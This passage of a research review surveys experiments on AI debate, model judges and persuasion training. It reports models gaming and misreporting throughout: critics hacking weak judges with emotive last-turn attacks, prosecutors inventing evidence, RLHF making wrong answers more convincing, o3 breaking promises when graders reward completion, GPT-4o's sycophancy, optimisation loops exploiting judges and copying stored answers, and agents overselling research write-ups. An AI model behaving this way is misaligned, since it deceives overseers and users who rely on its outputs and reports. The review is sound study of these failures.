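Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, and saw the critic hack the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both the prover and the critic on the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the Qwen model itself in another.

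The prover's accuracy on new problems rose in every run, including when it trained alone. With the Llama judge, debate did better than having the prover train alone but worse than training it on correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish.

Meanwhile, the judges rejected more and more correct solutions. In the version where the critic speaks twice, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to use strong, emotive language to call every solution inadequate. It had also learned to agree with the prover in its first critique and then attack in its final turn, when the prover could no longer reply. The Qwen judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

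The prover's accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse, as happened with the harsh critic in the table. But the evidence for the rise is preliminary, because Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the lone prover.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the Qwen model having largely mastered the MATH problems before training. This is plausible, because if 95% of solutions are correct, honest criticism can win only about one debate in twenty, and a critic has much more to gain from attacking correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiment, about a third of Alice's solutions were wrong at the start.

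Two details count against this as the main explanation. Wells and colleagues limited each turn to 768 tokens, which left the prover room to improve, and its accuracy did rise. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the judge had nearly mastered its task, but this was the Qwen judge, which resisted the critic better than the Llama judge did.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, in which the critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, gets no reward for honesty, and speaks last. But Bob had the same one-sided reward and also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment, where the judge's verdicts stayed stable, so these two features can't be enough to cause the failure by themselves. Speaking last may still matter when the judge is weak, since DeepMind's weakened judge did better once Alice could reply. However, her reply also gave the judge more information, so that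 result doesn't isolate the effect of speaking last.

The length of the critiques is a better-supported explanation. A turn of 768 tokens holds more than 500 words, several times Bob's limit, and DeepMind's critic dominated the game when it had no limit. The strength of the judge probably matters as well. Bluffs misled DeepMind's weakened judge even with the limit, and the Llama judge deteriorated faster than the Qwen judge. Still, the tricks that Wells and colleagues describe rely more on tone and timing than on length. Repeating their experiment with 100-word critiques would show how much the limit contributes.

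They also suggest penalising the critic when the prover exposes a false objection, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether such changes would make debate robust or whether the critic would keep finding new tricks.

### Whether the critic needs training

If critics learn to mislead, a developer might prefer to leave the critic untrained. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested this using best-of-N sampling in place of training, because it takes less compute. The method draws N solutions and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, somewhat as longer training would. They applied the same method to the critic, keeping the critiques that lowered the judge's score most.

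For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge. The main analysis covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

On the programming questions without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic countered this effect on both programming and formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where extra reasoning by the prover helped more.

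One published example shows how a critique can win for a bad reason. The task is to calculate the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposed program used a formula that gives 6 steps for two arms of length 1. One critique also got 6 for this case and found no error there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique got 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

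The true value is 5. The first step reaches one end, and every two steps after that have an even chance of reaching the other, which takes four more steps on average. The judge was therefore right that the program was wrong, but it relied on a calculation that was also wrong. The same kind of miscalculation could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

The finding that an untrained critic is enough seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment. In preliminary runs of that experiment, frozen critics did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-N sampling can only choose among solutions that the model would already write, while a long training run can develop new ones aimed at a fixed critic's weaknesses. Irving describes the same danger when he compares this to Go players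 who train against an opponent of fixed strength. Gould and colleagues also say that critic training might help under stronger pressure than they applied, and that their samples were too small to detect modest effects.

According to a follow-up comment on their post, averaging the judge's score over ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking out the harshest critique added little in most settings. If this also holds in full training runs, developers could get much of the benefit of debate from several independent critiques, without rewarding any model for winning. But the prover might eventually learn to exploit flaws the critics share.

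### The first trial of prover-estimator debate

All of these experiments use simple forms of debate, in which a critic attacks a whole solution. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full trial of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The estimator gives a probability to each part of the prover's argument, and the prover is rewarded for finding wrong estimates.

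The experiment used questions about long reading passages and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged whether the final subclaims were true. The estimator trained in every round to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and these verdicts. The prover trained in every fifth round, on rewards for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. Because the verdicts came from stronger models, the experiment doesn't show how the protocol would work when only a weak judge is available.

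Neither player learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated without a clear trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about one half.

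Guan and Hou describe this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They also write in their abstract that the models found ways to exploit the estimator. The measurements don't support that claim, because a prover that has hardly changed can't have learned to exploit anything. The case for a structural problem is also weak, because Guan and Hou list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes.

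The trial does show that the protocol needs a prover that can already break a claim into relevant parts. Guan and Hou propose to establish this ability, and to train the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, before the prover and estimator compete. Their experiment did not get far enough to test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

### Model judges in legal cases

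Many disputes that people might want a model to judge have no answer key, unlike problems in mathematics and programming. In a study from Maynooth University and University College Dublin, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested model judges on real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. One model argued each side and a third gave the verdict. *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average across 20 combinations of models, and more than 90% in some match-ups. All the judges could be swayed, though larger ones were somewhat more resistant.

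Suttle told Scottish Legal News that judges should be open to persuasion, since otherwise hearing the parties would be pointless. A stronger advocate may win because it finds a relevant precedent that the weaker one missed. We can't tell from win rates alone whether an advocate won this way or through style.

Win rates can show the minimum share of a judge's verdicts that must be wrong. Suppose two advocates argue every case twice, switching sides in between, and the stronger one wins 71% of the time. It must have won from both sides in at least 42% of cases. If each case has one right outcome, one of the two verdicts in each of those cases was wrong, so at least 21% of all the verdicts were wrong. At a win rate of 58%, the minimum is 8%. A developer could run this test on a judge before training against it, without knowing the right answer to any case. A low result wouldn't prove that the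 judge was reliable, because a judge that makes the same mistake whoever is arguing would pass.

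## Experiments that reward changed beliefs or human approval

A prover that writes its own answer can persuade a flawed judge by getting the answer right, but a prover assigned a conclusion to defend can increase its reward only by changing what the judge believes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to defend assigned conclusions and found that the models learned to invent evidence.

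### Prosecutors and a model juror

The task uses records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a list of evidence. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and receives the whole list. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and receives only a case summary and the prosecutor's statements. After each of three rounds, the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is the total rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, so the prosecutor is rewarded for persuading the juror of guilt whether or not the defendant is guilty.

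A neutral juror starts at a probability of 50%, while a stubborn juror starts at 10% and is told to demand overwhelming evidence. Over 100 training steps, the 4B prosecutor's average effect on the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86, which raised the juror's average final probability from 59% to 96%. The 8B prosecutor's effect rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Meanwhile, fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six.

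In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model told the juror about a handwritten note and a pub's surveillance video, neither of which was in the evidence. It also said that only one of the men could enter the room where the bag was hidden, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door.

The prosecutor was told to be honest, and the juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever it revealed "is always true". This is the assumption in economic models where an adviser can withhold evidence but not forge it. Here the prosecutor could forge evidence, and the juror had no reason to suspect this and no way to check. The fabrication rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would fabricate evidence if the juror could ask to see the note.

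After training, the 4B model fabricated evidence in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn, more sceptical one. Scepticism encourages disclosure in Grossman's market, but a prosecutor that can lie has more reason to invent evidence when a juror demands specific proof.

After training, the same models also fabricated substantially more on tasks they had not been trained on, in which they played a house seller or a nutritionist. The 8B model's number of fabrications more than doubled.

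### Honest and dishonest strategies

To see how the prosecutors' methods changed, Wei and colleagues checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, adapted from an earlier taxonomy. They class 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 31 | Evidence, logical appeal, expert endorsement, storytelling, compliments, time pressure |
| Distortive | 4 | False information, misrepresentation, false promises, rumours |
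| Coercive | 7 | Threats, belief coercion, authority impersonation, procedural manipulation |

False information means adding something that is not in the evidence, and misrepresentation means distorting the evidence. Belief coercion means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach, and procedural manipulation means misstating the rules, such as who bears the burden of proof.

The aligned group includes strategies other than honest argument, such as compliments and time pressure. These could help convict an innocent defendant as easily as a guilty one, so a prosecutor that avoided all 11 misaligned strategies might still persuade the juror without proving anything.

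The model that played the juror also did the checking, this time with access to the evidence list. In a sample of 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on the misaligned strategies. They may have been more likely to agree because they were reviewing verdicts the model had already given.

Wei and colleagues then looked at which strategies worked across 8,800 games. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some models and prompts are more persuasive, so they removed these average differences before correlating each strategy with the juror's final belief. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, but logical appeal and anchoring (setting an early reference point) also correlated positively.

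The reward therefore didn't specifically favour dishonesty, but it gave the prosecutor no reason to avoid it. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could reinforce whichever successful strategies were easiest to find. Fabrication also lets a prosecutor keep producing evidence after the real evidence runs out. The correlations can't show how much each strategy contributed, because prosecutors often used several together.

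### Deception or failure to notice

A model acting as prosecutor might invent a witness knowingly, or it might lose track of the evidence. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. In one version, the model saw the case and the evidence without playing a role. In the other, the judge interrupted the model partway through its argument as prosecutor and asked a question that it had to answer truthfully.

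A fabrication looks like deception if the model recognises its claim as false, and like what Wei and colleagues call hallucination if the model accepts the claim as true. They found signs of both. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but later models were worse than earlier ones at recognising any given set.

The models also made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues attribute this to hallucination under pressure, but a model trained to keep the juror convinced might also defend a claim it knows to be false. This objection applies less to the version without a role. But a model that recognises a false claim when asked about it may not have noticed it was false while writing.

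A later experiment gives better evidence about why the prosecutors fabricated. The researchers trained them to detect fabrications during the persuasion training. The prosecutors became nearly perfect at detection but used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. If they had fabricated mainly because they failed to notice it, this training should have helped more. The reward for changing the juror's mind was probably the larger cause.

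### What reduced the dishonesty

The other remedies gave the prosecutor a list of allowed and forbidden strategies in its prompt, examples of games without any misaligned strategies, or a penalty. The model itself or GPT-5.4-mini wrote the example games.

| Remedy | Fall in misaligned strategies (4B, 8B) | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 6%, 14% | Before persuasion training |
| Guidance and its own clean games | 19%, 27% | Before persuasion training |
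| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45%, 16% | Before persuasion training |
| Guidance and a penalty | 57%, 55% | After 200 training steps |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's games and a penalty | 72%, 61% | After 200 training steps |

Once training rewarded belief change without a penalty, the improvements faded, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the originals. In some games, the prosecutor identified the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and then used them anyway.

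The penalty subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game, which made the prosecutors less persuasive than those trained without it. Training with guidance and the penalty still increased their effect on the juror by 27% for the 4B model and 26% for the 8B model. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's clean games raised these gains to 31% and 49%.

The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One possible reason is that it applied only once per strategy in each game, so a prosecutor that had already invented one witness could invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing every fabricated claim would remove this loophole.

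The same model calculated the penalty and measured the improvement, so some of the fall may come from prosecutors learning to avoid detection by that model. The human review is some evidence against this, since it included games by penalised models, but it was small. Results were similar with a different model as juror and with a 14B prosecutor. It is unknown whether human jurors would respond in the same way.

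### When human approval is the reward

Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

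The first task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The second task was to write programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

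They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge answers from before and after training, allowing up to 3 minutes per reading question and 10 per program. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
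| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change at −1.8 points, against the 9.4-point rise in approval.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, and those who checked programs took slightly longer. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find because the code was better organised.

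Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than in the main runs. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated when judging programs. On the reading task, they often said they were unsure, because training had rewarded correct answers without improving the explanations.

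This comparison is the most informative part of the study because both sets of models went through reinforcement learning, but wrong answers became much more convincing only when the reward was an imperfect stand-in for correctness. The result also agrees with the finding by Kirchner and colleagues that rewarding a model only for correct answers does not make its reasoning easy to check.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the main results. They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

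We therefore can't infer what ordinary RLHF does from the false positive rates in the table. They may still show what happens when a reward is badly flawed, since people judged real outputs from the trained models. The comparison with true correctness fits this narrower conclusion, but it would be more convincing if someone repeated it with corrected training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The test counted misleading language, so it doesn't show how many people that language would mislead.

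### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to do a task well and one that tries to please its grader behave identically when the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behaviour.

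For example, a model can write code with single or double quotation marks. The researchers fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. They fine-tune another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses double quotes more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to include both preferences, because a model trained only on the grader's preference might generalize it to users.

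Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any preference they had read about.

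In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards completion | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
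| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

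Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also responded more to the grader's supposed preferences. On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version whose training had led it to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

The evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks, and it was mixed on two of the four main tests. But if reward-seeking is common, a prover may adapt to a new verifier as soon as it learns how the verifier decides, without further training. It would then start supplying proofs sooner if the verifier is sound, or exploiting the verifier's flaws sooner if it isn't.

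### How persuasive models are with people

The Old Bailey experiment used a model juror that may have been unusually trusting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in 6,923 human participants across 18,978 conversations. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

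| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected through a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

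The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

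The AI's advantage thus seems to have come mainly from how much information it could supply. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI with fewer than five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase after coaching, while the AI made 12. The limit also changed both the length and the speed of replies, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

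Most of the effect had worn off among participants who returned five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably. The immediate effect matters more for a verifier who has to decide straight after an argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues prompted existing models to provide information and did not train them to persuade. Further training may not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 Americans political texts from an 8-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the previous stage. Training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments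 added 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

This result is consistent with the courtroom experiment, because the preference training used a fixed collection of arguments, whereas the prosecutors could try new ones and find out immediately whether they had worked. A developer who rewarded a model for changing people's minds in live conversations would give it the same opportunity.

### True information and fabrication

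Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had trouble telling true claims from false ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Strong persuasion doesn't require fabrication, however. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a chatbot's claims scored above the accuracy threshold, and the chatbot still changed people's views. A model discussing public policy can draw on many true facts, whereas the Old Bailey prosecutors had only a fixed list, which may be one reason they invented so much.

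A verifier needs different defences against false claims and true but selective ones. Checking claims against the evidence can expose an invented witness, but it won't reveal that the prosecutor left out the defendant's alibi. Wei and colleagues allowed such omissions. They measured the prosecutor's strategies and the juror's belief but not whether the verdicts were right, so even their most honest prosecutors might have secured wrongful convictions. As in the economic models, the juror would need to know what was missing or hear from an opponent who could supply it.

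Requiring accuracy can still help when the facts mostly favour one side, as they did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. It would probably help less on a policy question where each side has plenty of true facts to choose from.

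## Evidence from deployed systems

Deployed systems are harder for outsiders to study than experimental ones, because outsiders usually don't know what training rewarded and can't train a second model on a different reward for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, for example, describes training data in broad categories, such as public information from the internet, which reveals little about what training rewarded. The best-documented case of a deployed model winning approval it didn't deserve comes from a company that examined its own training.

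### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about a day.

The update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies this term to models that exploit quirks in the people evaluating them, so that their answers look better without being better. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such agreement can win approval whether or not the user is right, so it is persuasion rather than proof, even though the model didn't have to change anyone's mind.

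OpenAI published two explanations of why a GPT‑4o update made the model more sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

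An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises user approval by 0.5. If user approval has a weight of 20% and the primary reward has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.06. If one change raises the weight of user approval to 25%, flattery still lowers the total by 0.025. If a second change raises the weight to 30%, flattery increases the total by 0.01, so training starts to encourage it.

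OpenAI knows what it rewarded, which makes its explanation more credible than an outsider's guess. But it called the explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports training the same model without the new reward, so the thumbs-up data may have caused most of the change or only a small part of it.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what training had just rewarded, and a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass.

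Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when quantitative results are good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models early. Long-term satisfaction is harder to increase through flattery, but it still measures approval, and a user who never discovers a mistake may stay satisfied.

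### A habit with a clearer cause

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The reward was used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the other modes.

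The habit was most common where the reward applied, which allows a comparison that the GPT-4o case does not. Mentions also fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but they rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes, so a reward meant for one setting can affect behaviour elsewhere. Mentioning goblins doesn't persuade anyone, though, and the case is useful mainly as an example of what is needed to trace a behaviour to its cause.

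Goblins and flattery are also both visible to users. If a model learned to write buggy code that looked convincing, the users it convinced would not know to report it. We therefore can't judge from the known cases how common the problem is. They leave out failures that nobody has noticed, as well as the many models whose rewards worked as intended, which companies have less reason to write about.

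Some products now continuously use people's reactions as a reward. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company can retrain on live use and release again about every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, a data science publication, the signals that count towards the reward include whether the user keeps the model's edit and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In Cursor's test, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

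A user who runs the code is checking it to some extent, so a kept edit is better evidence of good code than a thumbs-up. Both measures could still improve because the model's mistakes have become harder to see. Distinguishing this from real improvement would take a measure that training doesn't reward, such as the number of bugs found in kept edits months later. Cursor acknowledges that models are good at reward hacking.

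### Production loops with a model as judge

The reward is easier to identify when a company optimises a system's instructions instead of its weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of doing this in a loop for commercial contracts, legal compliance and code quality. One model rewrites a working system's prompt, a judge scores the results, and the loop keeps versions that score well. The loop optimises only the score, and every change is text that a person can read.

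Wahi records eleven kinds of failure. Some began with the judge, which gave high marks to tidy code with serious faults. Others began in the software around it. In one case, the rewriting model destroyed the judge's scoring instructions, and the software gave everything a middling score when it couldn't read the output. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own had been, so the loop accepted the broken version as an improvement. In another case, a data error marked a correct finding as wrong, and the loop deleted the rules that had produced it.

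The case closest to the persuasion experiments involved written explanations, which a judge compared with a human reviewer's. The loop found, without being given this information, that the judge weighted certain terms heavily, and it rewrote the prompt so that every explanation included them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

Four rounds of revisions to the judge's instructions did little to help, and its exact agreement with the reference scores for 54 code repositories fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. This is modest evidence about human judgement, because a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the repositories.

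Wahi's main remedy is to let fixed, mechanical checks overrule the judge. The software rejects changes that are too large or that break the required output format, and it reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate. Systems under test run in a sealed environment because some had found stored answers and copied them. One of these scored 100% on contract analysis, but only 68.1% once it could no longer access the answers. Wahi also includes test cases that no system can pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

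In about fifty rounds of optimisation, the records show 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell | 6 |
| The new prompt told the system to use forbidden tools | 3 |
| The new prompt contained too many examples | 2 |
| The scoring instructions were broken | 1 |
| The system passed an impossible test | 1 |

A model reviewer had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are good examples of a mechanical check catching what a model missed. The total of 13 is less impressive than it looks, however, because Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the broken scoring instructions, and that the two changes with too many examples probably followed a looser limit that the rewriting model had been given.

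The checks also miss a kind of failure that one would expect from the experiments. A change that copies terms the judge scores highly raises the pass rate, so the rule against lower scores doesn't block it. Testing on new cases wouldn't expose the trick either if the same judge marks them, which fits the finding by Kenton and colleagues that tricks learned against a judge carry over easily to new problems. Exposing it requires a separate measure of whether the system finds real defects, and that measure requires labels from people.

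These examples show the cause more directly than the GPT-4o withdrawal does, because the loop had one objective and its edits are on record. But they come from one engineer's systems and one family of models. Most of the test sets had fewer than twenty cases, Wahi ran each measurement once, and the systems are not public.

### Research reports that oversell

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe behaviour that fits the worry but whose cause is unknown. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. It then compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjusting for slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

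Both models' write-ups suggested more success than this. When they stopped making progress, the models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If a useless technique's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

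The write-ups also described each technique at length without making clear that it did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They resemble the reports of Milgrom's salesman, who shows only the most favourable facts. A reader who checked each statement separately would have found little wrong, so Epoch's researchers had to look at the transcripts and the experiments themselves.

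A reward for impressing a judge could produce write-ups that omit failed attempts, but so could imitation of human papers, which also tend to omit them. The models were also instructed to beat a strong baseline, which may have added pressure. Owen and Bye call the repeated runs likely reward hacking, but say it is unclear how much they reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A test like the one OpenAI used to measure reward-seeking could help separate these explanations.

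Evidence from other tasks suggests the behaviour isn't limited to Epoch's test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR cautions that the rate may reflect the prompts as well as the model's own tendencies. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that a study found integrity defects in 84% of 135 AI-generated papers, and that the study highlights the limits of checking only the finished manuscript.

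Models behaved better in a large project where other agents could rerun the work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 research agents that shared their code and data for twelve weeks and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. In the first participating laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, though no rule required it. The project used different models and tasks from Epoch's, so we can't credit the difference to checking alone, but disclosure theory would predict this behavior when claims are easy to verify.

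### The missing effects of AI persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the influence of AI persuasion outside experiments, in the US midterm elections, and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% were still engaged after an hour, or roughly two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

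The election results are weak evidence, because many things influence voters and an advertisement, unlike a chatbot, can't answer objections. The canvassing figures are more relevant. They suggest, as Tadepalli also concludes, that the difficulty was getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade elite debaters, but their participants had agreed in advance to hold a conversation.

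*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, likewise gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense that includes building relationships and winning attention. Even in the experiment where AI raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, the donations were less than a pound.

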